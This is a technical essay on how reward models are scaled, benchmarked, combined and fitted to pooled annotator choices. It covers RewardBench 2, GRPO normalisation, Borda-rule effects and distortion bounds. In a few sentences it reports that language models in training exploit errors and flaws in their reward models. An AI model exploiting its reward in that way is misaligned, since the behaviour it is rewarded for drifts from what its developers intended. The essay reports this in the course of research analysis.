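These distances discard, by design, the information that economists have found hardest to compare between people. Suppose R₁ = (0, 1, 2) came from Ann's judgments and R₂ = (5, 105, 205) from Ben's. Ben's larger numbers might reflect a smaller unit or higher stakes, and the distance is 0 in both cases. We can conclude that Ann and Ben have the same preferences, but we learn nothing about how much either stands to gain. Robbins could have accepted this distance and kept all his doubts about comparing satisfactions, since it uses only each person's own preferences and an openly stated convention.

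The convention has a limited effect on the distance. Skalse and colleagues prove that any two distances that bound regret both above and below agree up to constant factors. For a given environment, if one STARC distance between two reward functions is tiny, all the others are small too. In this sense, Skalse and colleagues consider the problem of measuring distance essentially solved.

Constant factors can still change which of two reward functions is closer to the true one. Suppose the true rewards for three actions are (0, 1, 10), and the two candidates are (0, 1, 2) and (4, 0, 11). If the scaling and the final distance both use squares, the distances are 0.43 and 0.45, so (0, 1, 2) is closer. If both use absolute values, the distances are 0.42 and 0.41, so (4, 0, 11) is closer, even though it reverses the order of the first two actions. An engineer choosing between two learned functions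 with similar scores would do better to examine the errors each one makes.

The scaling convention matters far more for adding two reward functions than for measuring the distance between them. Suppose P and Q from the previous section assign rewards to five actions, with P = (1, 0.1, 0.5, 0, 0) and Q = (0, 1, 0.5, 1, 0). After subtracting each function's average, dividing by its range gives a straight-line distance of 1.63 between them. Scaling both to unit length instead, which equalises their variances, gives 1.74. Both distances indicate strong disagreement, and they differ by only 7 per cent. But if we add the rescaled functions to choose one action for both people, B wins with equal ranges and A wins with equal variances. On P's original scale, this changes the reward from 0.1 to 1.

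## What reward model benchmarks measure and what they ignore

Distances such as EPIC and STARC ignore a reward function's unit but account for the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards. Most reward model benchmarks ignore both, because they only check whether a reward model ranks responses correctly. The ranking is enough when a developer uses a reward model to pick the best of several responses. When a developer uses it to train a language model, the sizes of the gaps also affect how far and how fast the language model changes.

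### How a benchmark scores a reward model

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts from six areas: factuality, maths, safety, following precise instructions, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. A typical prompt comes with one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the reward model passes if it gives the correct response the highest score. Random guessing would pass 25 per cent of the time. The final result is the average over the six areas.

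A question such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has several right answers and needs a different test. Part of the mark depends on whether every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. The rest depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring right answers. Suppose two right answers score 5 and 4 and a wrong one scores 2. The reward model passes both parts, because the lower right answer beats the wrong one by 2 and the right answers differ by only 1. Replacing each score r with e^r gives 148.4, 54.6 and 7.4. The order is the same, but the lower right answer now beats the wrong one by 47.2 while the right answers differ by 93.8, so the reward model fails the second part.

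Comparing scores across prompts also requires a common unit, just as adding Ann's and Ben's utilities did. Tripling all the scores on one prompt can change which of two language models has the higher average. The table sorts the usual measures by which rescalings leave them unchanged.

| Measure | Changes that don't affect it | A change that can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within a prompt; picking the best of n responses | Any increasing transformation, even a different one for each prompt | Reversing the order of two scores |
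| The gap test for questions with several right answers | A separate unit and zero for each prompt | Replacing r with e^r |
| Which of two language models has the higher average reward on the same prompts | A shared unit, with a separate zero for each prompt | Tripling the scores on one prompt |
| Pearson correlation with other scores, over all prompts together | A shared unit and a shared zero | Adding 100 to the scores on one prompt |
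| The average score itself | None | Adding 1 to every score |

If all judgments are equally noisy, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, a developer can compare two language models by their average reward on the same prompts. Averages from different sets of prompts or from different reward models are not comparable, because the rewards for each prompt include an arbitrary constant.

### When the size of a reward matters

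Developers usually train a language model to earn high rewards but penalise it for moving too far from the model they started with, π_base. They maximise

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base),

where the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_base(y | x)) over the responses the new model writes. It is 0 if the two models are identical, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't help, so r − (1/β)·log(π/π_base) must be the same for every response to a prompt. The best policy is therefore

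π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β·r(x, y)).

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write two responses whose rewards differ by 1. If β is 1, the trained model favours the one with the higher reward by e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. Tripling the rewards raises the odds to e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1, but doesn't change the reward model's accuracy or which response it would pick from a set. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the odds, since it multiplies all the probabilities by the same factor before they are scaled to sum to 1.

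A developer could cancel the tripling by dividing β by 3. But no single β can correct rewards whose units differ between prompts, or whose gaps are in the wrong proportions. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) give an example of wrongly proportioned gaps in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. Suppose annotators would prefer one response over a reference answer 99 per cent of the time, and another 99.9 per cent of the time. If the reference answer is already good, a person would see little difference between the two responses. But their Bradley–Terry rewards differ by 2.3, so with β at 1, training multiplies the odds in favour of the slightly better response by 10.

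Wang and colleagues propose replacing the reward r with log σ(r − r_ref), the logarithm of the probability of beating a reference answer whose reward is r_ref. This keeps every response in the same order, so a benchmark that checks only order would give the original and transformed rewards the same result, although they train different language models. Someone has to choose the reference, and the choice matters because improvements well above it count for very little. Wang and colleagues suggest setting r_ref to the 85th percentile of the rewards of the starting model's responses.

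### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

The sizes of the gaps between rewards also affect how quickly a language model learns. Training adjusts the probability of each sampled response according to how far its reward is above or below the average for the prompt. If all the rewards are nearly equal, each adjustment is tiny. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this through reward variance, which is half the average squared gap between the rewards of two responses sampled independently from the language model. For two equally likely responses with rewards of 0.4 and 0.6, the variance is 0.01.

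The time training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount provably grows at least in proportion to the reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer. When the variance is low, the training objective is nearly flat, and it can't quickly become steep because its higher derivatives are small too.

Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, because the reward model can rank every response correctly while giving nearly the same reward to all the responses the language model is likely to write. Training can be much faster with an almost completely inaccurate reward model if it gives one truly good response a far higher reward than all the others. That response soon becomes common, and the order of the others hardly matters. Razin and colleagues also prove that which of two reward models is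 better can depend on the language model being trained, because a large gap in reward between two responses has little effect if the language model almost never writes one of them.

Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the variance by 100 without improving the reward model, so Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on the same scale before comparing them. The variances can still differ. Two reward models might both use the full range from 0 to 1, but one might give 0 to gibberish and 0.90 to 0.95 to everything a language model is likely to write. A developer can compensate with a higher learning rate and a weaker KL penalty if the rewards for likely responses are this close together on every prompt, but no single adjustment works for all the prompts if the rewards are close together on some and far apart on others.

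For their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used an existing reward model as the true reward and trained five other reward models on its judgments, varying the share of prompts whose training pairs came from the language model. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's scores without changing their order.

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's own responses | Accuracy on other responses |
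|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own responses | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| True order, small gaps | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The reward model that ranked responses perfectly but scored them close together raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the learned models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, gains from the learned models levelled off sooner and could reverse, as the language model began to exploit their errors.

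After one epoch, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses. The negative correlation means little, because there were only six reward models and Razin and colleagues had designed one of them to be accurate but slow. An average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. But that average depends on how rewards are normalised, since doubling every reward would quadruple the variances without changing the accuracies.

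Accuracy still matters. In a second experiment with four public reward models and several language models, the reward model with the highest variance always produced the largest increase in its own reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest increase in the true reward. The best reward model for increasing the true reward depended on the language model.

### How well benchmarks predict results

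Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for picking the best of n responses, so accuracy benchmarks ought to predict success at that task. Malik and colleagues found that they do when they had each of 113 reward models pick from 16 responses to prompts from seven standard evaluations, covering skills such as maths, coding and factual recall. The reward models' average performance had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 results.

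Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter language model by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor training results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced language models of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped because they came from a different base model than the one being trained. Performance also fell when the reward model had learned from different prompts than those used in PPO.

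One possible explanation, based on Razin and colleagues' theory, is that a reward model might separate one language model's responses well and another's badly. Whatever the cause, Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using the reward model itself.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with a list of things the person asking wanted the answer to cover. The AI model Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covers them and another that deliberately avoids them. Human raters gave both kinds of response an average of at least 4.3 out of 5 for general quality, but for meeting the user's wishes, the first kind averaged about 4.9 and the second about 1.5.

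Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas, 75.94 per cent, though it may have had an advantage in judging its own writing. In these tests the reward models were given the question but not the user's history or wishes, so they could beat chance only because some personal wishes are also things most people want. Adding the user's past questions lowered accuracy, but using a separate model to first turn those questions into a list of likely wishes usually recovered the loss.

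Ma and colleagues call accuracy on their benchmark "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a language model, but their evidence is much weaker than that claim. They ranked six reward models by accuracy and by the quality of the responses each produced when used with a language model of 0.5 billion parameters. The rank correlation between the two was 0.26 for best-of-16 selection and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two older personalised benchmarks. None of these correlations is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, which with six models requires about 0.89. A measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking was more favourable, at 0.92 and 0.93 against 0.66 to 0.70 for the older benchmarks. Using thousands of questions makes each model's accuracy precise, but it doesn't make up for having only six models to rank.

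### Combining reward models

Developers often combine several reward models to reduce the effect of one model's errors or to reward several qualities at once. Any way of combining them includes a choice of scale. An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same purpose. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) explains that each model's scores in an ensemble may be shifted by a different constant for each prompt, which makes the minimum or median of those scores meaningless.

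For example, one model might score two responses at 4 and 2, and another might score them at 1 and 2. A cautious developer who compares the lowest score for each response picks the second, because 2 is higher than 1. Adding 5 to both of the other model's scores changes none of its predictions, but the lowest scores become 4 and 2, so the developer picks the first response. The average favours the first response either way. Similarly, moving Ben's zero changed the result under leximin but not under the sum. *Helping or Herding?* solves this problem with a small penalty during training that pushes the two scores in each pair of responses to add up to zero. This gives the models a common convention for the zero, so a developer can use the minimum.

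*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) compares ten independently trained reward models and finds that the gap between the rewards for two responses to the same prompt varies widely from model to model. Free constants can't explain this, because they cancel when one reward is subtracted from the other. The paper attributes the variation to real disagreement about which responses are better, but some of it may only reflect differences in the models' units.

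When reward models judge different qualities, the one with the largest gaps between its scores dominates a plain sum. To prevent this, *DARC* (2026) subtracts each scorer's average for the prompt and divides by its standard deviation "to make aggregation meaningful". *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) does the same across a batch of prompts. Both are versions of equal variance, which makes the scores comparable only by assuming that each quality should have equal influence. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), on image editing, instead uses each sample's win rate against the others in its batch. If every win counts the same whatever its margin, this is the Borda rule, so the order of two images can depend on which other images the system drew.

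*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) trained separate reward models for about a dozen principles, such as factuality and conciseness, and fitted the weights for their sum to human preferences. Fitting removes the problem of units, because if one model's scores tripled, its fitted weight would fall to a third. But the weights also reflect whatever preferences are in the data. The sycophancy model, which gave higher scores to less sycophantic responses, got a negative weight because people had tended to prefer the more sycophantic ones.

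Williams also tried the minimum, the median, the Nash product and other rules, and found no difference between them beyond noise. This is weak evidence that the choice doesn't matter, because the comparison used a small, old language model, GPT-2-medium, and some of the principles gave similar judgments, which made the rules less likely to produce different results. The Nash product formula also multiplied the scores without subtracting a reference outcome, so its result depended on the arbitrary zero of each model's scores.

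Wang and colleagues' transformation gives the sum of rewards a definite meaning. Suppose one response has a 90 per cent chance of beating the reference answer on helpfulness and on harmlessness, while another has a 45 per cent chance on helpfulness and a 99 per cent chance on harmlessness. The raw Bradley–Terry rewards add up to 4.4 for both responses, because a very high score on one quality makes up for a poor score on the other. Adding the transformed rewards is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second. If judgments of the two qualities are independent, these are the chances that each response beats the reference answer on both.

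In Wang and colleagues' experiments, this method produced language models that were both more helpful and more harmless than those trained on the plain sum, at every strength of the KL penalty. Like the Nash product, it favours balanced results and depends on a reference point for each quality.

### Dividing by the standard deviation for each prompt

A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, rescales rewards separately for every prompt. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning models. The language model writes a group of G responses to a prompt, and response i gets an advantage of

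Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

GRPO training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. It calculates advantages using the equal-variance convention, applied to prompts instead of people. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that changing the unit or the zero of the rewards doesn't change the advantages. With two responses per prompt, the advantages are 1 and −1 whenever the rewards differ, so only the order of the rewards matters.

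Suppose two responses to a question about a drug overdose have rewards of 8 and 0, and two birthday greetings have rewards of 5.1 and 5.0. GRPO gives both pairs advantages of 1 and −1. This is sensible if the unit of reward varies arbitrarily from prompt to prompt, but it discards information if the larger gap reflects higher stakes.

Rescaling is harder to justify when a program marks each answer as right or wrong, as in much training on maths. The average reward for a prompt is then the model's success rate p, which has a natural zero and unit. Dividing by the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), gives a small improvement in p a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)). This weight is 2 at a success rate of 50 per cent, and 4.6 at both 5 and 95 per cent. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this distortion a "difficulty bias".

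Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that with large groups, GRPO maximises the average of 2·arcsin(√p) instead of the average of p, where p is the model's success rate on a prompt. Raising one success rate from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.20 to this measure, while raising another from 0.05 to 0.12 adds 0.26. GRPO therefore gives more weight to the second improvement, although it adds fewer correct answers. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer this measure to p itself. They add that both measures have the same optimum if there is only one prompt, or if the model can learn to answer every prompt perfectly.

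That result doesn't cover rewards that depend on the other responses in the group, such as a bonus for variety. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation can then change the mix of answers training settles on, even for a single prompt. For one such bonus and groups of four, the division should move a probability from 0.875 to 0.686. In training, a 9-billion-parameter model settled at 0.695.

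*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation and the division by response length. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that hard prompts then have even less effect on training. Under GRPO, the size of a prompt's update is proportional to the standard deviation, which is 0.50 for a group of eight with four right answers and 0.33 for a group with one. Without the division, it is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, which is 0.25 and 0.11. On a set of 215,608 maths problems, very easy and very hard problems supplied 24.7 per cent of the training signal with the division and 13.9 per cent without it. Under either method, a group whose answers are all right or all wrong adds nothing to the training signal, and this happened in 44 per cent of groups of eight.

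The practical benefit of dropping the division is uncertain. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested Dr. GRPO in two runs on a model with about a billion parameters. Accuracy rose by 0.003 in one run and 0.018 in the other, gains about as large as the difference between the runs.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defends dividing by the standard deviation of rewards as a way of choosing step sizes. When the success rate on a prompt is near 0 or 1, the training objective for that prompt curves less, so training can safely take larger steps. In the paper's experiments at 1.5 billion parameters, dividing separately for each prompt worked better than not dividing, but at 7 billion it made no significant difference. Part of the paper's theory assumes that learning from one prompt doesn't interfere with learning from another, in which case the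 weights that the division gives to prompts affect only the speed of learning. When prompts do compete for what a model can learn, the weights also affect which ones improve.

Dividing by a small standard deviation also magnifies noise. If ten birthday greetings are equally good and a reward model's scores differ only by random errors of 0.05, GRPO treats those errors like real differences in quality. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum error in the update from a prompt is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) warns that the exaggerated advantages encourage models to exploit flaws in the reward, and recommends excluding low-variance prompts and adjusting the division.

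With several rewards, it also matters whether a developer adds them before or after dividing by the standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) considers two responses and two qualities, each worth 0 or 1. GRPO adds the rewards before dividing. If one response has neither quality, the other gets the same advantage whether it has one quality or both, because the division removes the difference between totals of 1 and 2. The paper's method, GDPO, divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them, so a response with both qualities gets twice the advantage of a response with one. It then divides all the advantages in the batch by the same number, which keeps their size stable without changing their proportions.

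GDPO raised accuracy on competition maths problems by up to 6.3 per cent for one model and 2.3 per cent for another, compared with GRPO. Dropping the division worked less well in a test of software tool use, where the model learned to choose the right tools but not to follow the required format.

GDPO also changes how much each reward counts. In the tool test, correctness ranged from −3 to 3 and format was 0 or 1, so a plain sum could give correctness up to six times as much influence. GDPO removes that difference by dividing each reward by its own standard deviation, so developers who think correctness matters more have to give it a larger weight. Liu and colleagues found that even large weights could fail when one quality was much easier to learn, because the model concentrated on the easy one. It was more reliable to reward the easy quality only in responses that met a set standard on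 the hard one.

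## Fitting one reward to the pooled choices of many annotators

Developers usually train one reward model on choices from many annotators. Each annotator compares different pairs of responses, but training treats all the choices as if one person had made them. This does little harm if the annotators want the same things and differ only through occasional mistakes, but if they want different things, the fitted reward is a compromise between them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that when people with different rewards each follow the Bradley–Terry model, a single Bradley–Terry model generally can't reproduce their pooled choices. Training finds the closest fit instead, which amounts to combining the annotators' preferences by a voting rule that nobody deliberately chose.

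### Why the fit follows the Borda rule

For a single prompt, let D(z) be the probability of drawing response z for a comparison, and let P(y over z) be the share of choices between y and z that favour y. Suppose that the two responses in each pair are independent draws from D, that the data are unlimited, and that training can give each response any score. Training then finds the scores r that maximise

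Σ D(y) · D(z) · P(y over z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where the sum covers all pairs. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For response y, this condition simplifies to

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average of P(y over z),

where both averages are over rivals z drawn from D. The right-hand side is y's Borda score, the chance that a random annotator prefers y to a random rival. The left-hand side is the chance that the fitted scores predict. It depends on y only through r(y), and it increases with r(y). A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

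Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) applied the result to reward models trained on data with "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a choice but isn't recorded, such as who made it. The ranking is the same under Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model.

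Real reward models can't give each response an arbitrary score, because one set of parameters scores every response. This constraint can make the result worse than the Borda rule. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response, the fitted reward can rank y above z even when every annotator prefers z. The weights that best fit the rest of the data may get that pair wrong.

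Some developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward. The fitted reward then ranks responses by the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals each response beats in a majority vote.

### Rivals and near-duplicates

A response's Borda score depends on which other responses it is compared with. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example with two equally common types of annotator.

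| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | **5** | 4 |

In the pooled choices, y₂ beats y₁ 50.2 per cent of the time and beats y₃ 52.0 per cent, while y₁ beats y₃ 57.5 per cent. Comparisons with y₃ therefore raise the fitted reward of y₁ more than that of y₂. If y₃ makes up 2 per cent of the sampled responses and the other two are equally common, the fitted reward ranks y₂ first, but if y₃'s share is 4 per cent, it ranks y₁ first. More data would not remove this dependence on sampling, because the rates are already exact.

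A near-duplicate can cause the same change. Suppose y₃ makes up 2 per cent of the sample, and the language model then begins to write a paraphrase of it just as often. The two together make up 4 per cent, so y₁ overtakes y₂, although no annotator has changed their mind. Language models often write the same answer in many slightly different ways, and the number of variants depends on the model rather than on anyone's preferences.

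Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang. The correction places similar responses close together in a space, and weights each response by the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response. Two paraphrases then split roughly the weight that one would have had alone. The correction works only as well as the measure of similarity. If the space puts "take two tablets" close to "take ten tablets", the correction will treat a dangerous answer as a copy of a safe one.

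The fitted ranking also depends on how noisy the annotators are. When the three responses are equally common, y₁ ranks first, but doubling every annotator's noise puts y₂ first. Doubling the noise has the same effect on choices as halving all the rewards, so changing everyone's unit by the same factor can change the pooled ranking, although it can't change the ranking by average reward.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* finds similar effects in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The paper treats the four answers as options and estimates rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The average reward is highest for "not at all likely", the Republicans' favourite. The Borda rule selects a milder answer that is the second or third choice of all three groups. Modestly changing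 how often each answer is the alternative in a comparison produces a different winner.

### Broad appeal and strong minorities

The Borda rule tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some people love. In another example from the same paper, a third of annotators value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third value short summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0. The rest value medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries both average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but medium summaries win 50.3 per cent of comparisons with each of the other lengths, so they get the highest fitted reward. Some people would welcome this because a medium summary is nobody's last choice, but it's harder to welcome when the people who lose out have a lot at stake.

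Aouad and colleagues give an example with only two options. Compared with the alternative, an option is worth +1 to 70 per cent of people and −M to the other 30 per cent. If M is 10, the average is 0.7·1 − 0.3·10 = −2.3. The majority choose the option 73.1 per cent of the time and the minority almost never do, so the pooled choice rate is

0.7 · σ(1) + 0.3 · σ(−10) = 51.2 per cent.

The fitted reward is the logarithm of the odds, which is +0.05. Training therefore favours an option that lowers average utility. Increasing M to a million barely changes this reward, because the minority already reject the option nearly every time and their choices can hardly shift further against it.

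Aouad and colleagues also prove a more general result. Suppose each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and the feature differences between the two responses in a pair are normally distributed. The fitted weights are then proportional to an average of people's own weights. In this average, each person counts in proportion to the variance of their choice, p(1 − p), averaged over pairs, where p is their probability of choosing the first response. The variance is 0.25 for someone who is undecided and about 0.01 for someone who is 99 per cent sure, so people with decisive preferences count for less.

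As a person's preferences get stronger, their influence on the fitted reward levels off, because their weight falls toward zero at the same rate as the strength of their preferences rises. Aouad and colleagues' claim that the people who care most are ignored in the limit is therefore too strong. Compared with someone for whom the utility gap between two random responses has a standard deviation of 1, a person with preferences ten times as strong has ten times as much influence on average utility, but only 1.90 times as much on the fitted reward. A person with preferences a hundred times as strong has 1.93 times as much influence on the fitted reward.

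### The sign estimator

Ordinary training penalises a reward model according to how improbable it makes each recorded choice. Aouad and colleagues propose a different objective. Their sign estimator is the reward whose ranking disagrees with the fewest recorded choices, and the aim is to rank the majority's choice higher in every pair of responses.

This gives the right order if people's deviations from average utility are symmetric, meaning that for everyone who values a response more than average, someone else values it less by the same amount. Suppose the better response has an average utility that is higher by t. One person in a matched pair then has a utility difference of t + d and the other has t − d. They choose the better response with probabilities σ(t + d) and σ(t − d), which are larger than σ(d) and σ(−d). Since σ(d) and σ(−d) add up to 1, the pair chooses the better response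 more than half the time on average, and so does the whole population.

Two equally common types always satisfy this condition, because one type is as far above the average as the other is below it. In the example with y₁, y₂ and y₃, the sign estimator therefore recovers the correct order, y₂, y₁, y₃, however often each response appears. But y₂ beats y₁ by only 50.2 to 49.8 per cent, so it would take over 200,000 judgments of that pair to distinguish this from a tie with reasonable confidence.

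The symmetry assumption fails in the 70–30 example, where one option benefits a large group a little and harms a small group a lot. That option still wins 51.2 per cent of choices, so the sign estimator also ranks it first. Symmetry is a standard assumption in economists' models of consumer choice, many of which use a normal distribution of tastes, but it is risky when deciding whether a language model should tell a joke that mildly amuses most people and deeply hurts a few.

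Aouad and colleagues tested their method, the sign estimator, on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer over the other in 43,834 pairs. The researchers then fitted a utility function to each person and treated the average of these functions as the true one. The angle between the learned and true weights was 63.2 degrees with ordinary training and 41.6 with the sign estimator, where 90 degrees would mean no relation. The sign estimator reduced the share of pairs that the learned reward ordered wrongly from 11.6 to 8.2 per cent. When they increased disagreement by multiplying everyone's deviations from the average, the reduction was larger, from 18.2 to 11.2 per cent in the most extreme case. The sign estimator also did better than sorting people into two, three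 or five groups and fitting a reward to each.

The simulated preferences were not exactly symmetric, so the method tolerates some departure from its assumption. But the test assumes that the average of the fitted utilities is the right target. In that average, a simulated person who prefers an answer with probability 95 per cent counts as having 2.7 times as much at stake as one who prefers it with probability 75 per cent.

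### Equal noise as a common unit

The average in the 70–30 example is −2.3 only if everyone's choices are equally noisy. If a person's noise has a spread of s, they choose an option worth u more than its rival with probability σ(u/s). Someone with a spread of 1 who values an option at 10 less than its rival therefore chooses it with probability σ(−10), or about once in 22,000 choices. Someone with a spread of 0.1 who values it at only 1 less chooses it equally often, so the choices alone can't distinguish a population with strong dislikes from one with milder dislikes and less noise.

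| | Majority (70%) | Minority (30%) | Pooled choice rate | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally noisy | +1, spread 1 | −10, spread 1 | 51.2% | **−2.3** |
| Minority a tenth as noisy | +1, spread 1 | −1, spread 0.1 | 51.2% | **+0.4** |

In the second population, the ordinary fit gets the sign right. More generally, if the minority's spread is s, the option is worth −10s to them and the average is 0.7 − 3s, which is negative only when s is more than about 0.23. Whether ordinary training has wronged the minority therefore depends on s, which their choices don't reveal.

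This problem is separate from the information lost through pooling. Halpern and colleagues explain that one anonymous comparison per person can't distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. If people's preferences meet certain structural conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of types. But even a million answers from each person would reveal only the ratio u/s, not that person's unit.

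Researchers fix the unit by assuming that everyone has the same s. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, explicitly assume a "common inverse temperature". Aouad and colleagues give every user's noise a scale of 1, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives every annotator's noise the same scale τ. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) notes that the usual DPO coefficient combines the strength of the KL penalty with the annotators' noise, and that one can convert it into units of noise only after fixing a normalisation. When a developer averages utilities across people, these assumptions serve as an interpersonal comparison, even though they look like technical details of a statistical model.

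The comparison is a version of Edgeworth's rule that the smallest noticeable differences count equally for everyone. When two options differ in utility by the spread of someone's noise, that person chooses the one they prefer 73 per cent of the time, which makes this gap a reasonable definition of a noticeable difference. If we measure each person's utility in these units, the option moves 70 per cent of people up one step and 30 per cent down ten, for an average of −2.3 steps however noisy their choices are. Someone who says that training ignored the minority's stronger preferences is therefore measuring strength of preference in noticeable steps.

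An annotator's consistency may not reflect how much is at stake for them. A careful annotator paid by the hour may just make fewer mistakes than a hurried one paid by the task.

The consistency of one person's choices can also be misleading about how strongly they prefer a response, since people may reject a spelling mistake as reliably as they reject dangerous medical advice. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) found in its experiments that the Bradley–Terry model poorly predicted annotators' direct ratings of how much better one response was than another.

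The pooled fit compares people differently, by adding up their probabilities of choosing each response. These run from 0 to 1 for everyone, so nobody can have more than one vote's worth of influence on a pair. If differences in consistency mostly reflect care and expertise, this limit sensibly avoids giving careful annotators extra weight, but if they mostly reflect stakes, it gives too little weight to the people who stand to lose most. Evidence from outside the choices, such as how long annotators take or what they would give up to get their way, could help decide which explanation is right, but someone would still have to argue that this evidence means the same thing for everyone.

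### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility a training method can lose in the worst case. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone chooses x over y with probability σ(β·(u(x) − u(y))), with the same β. A larger β means less noise. When β is about 4.6, people choose an option worth 1 over one worth 0 in 99 per cent of comparisons.

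The distortion of a method is

(highest average utility that any policy could reach) / (average utility of the policy the method produces),

for the population where this ratio is largest and with unlimited data. A perfect method has a distortion of 1. The ratio requires a meaningful zero as well as a common unit. If the averages are 0.3 and 0.1, the ratio is 3, but if everyone's utilities were 1 higher, it would be only 1.18.

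Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is close to β/2 when β is large. It is 1.08 when β is 1, 2.34 when β is 4.6, and 5.0 when β is 10.

The proof uses a population whose pooled choices give no information about which response has the highest average utility. Let β be 4.6, and suppose 18.7 per cent of people get a utility of 1 from response a and 0 from every other response. The rest get 0 from a and 0.1 from every other response. The minority nearly always choose a, and the majority choose it 38.7 per cent of the time, so the pooled rate is exactly 50 per cent. All the other comparisons are ties too. The average utility of a is 0.187, which is 2.3 times the 0.081 average for each of the others, but no method can identify a as the best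 response except by luck. Making the majority's utility smaller, while adjusting the group sizes to keep the ties, raises the ratio to as much as 2.34.

If each person makes several comparisons, a method could look for people who always choose a. But Gölz and colleagues prove that the bound still applies to every method that gives at most an average share of probability to a response that loses to every other response. Most voting rules that theorists consider reasonable meet this condition.

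The bound is low compared with earlier results on voting. When people choose without error, even randomized voting methods have a distortion that grows with the number of options, because someone who barely prefers x votes the same way as someone who strongly prefers it. Noise helps because people with weak preferences choose less consistently than people with strong ones.

### Nash learning from human feedback

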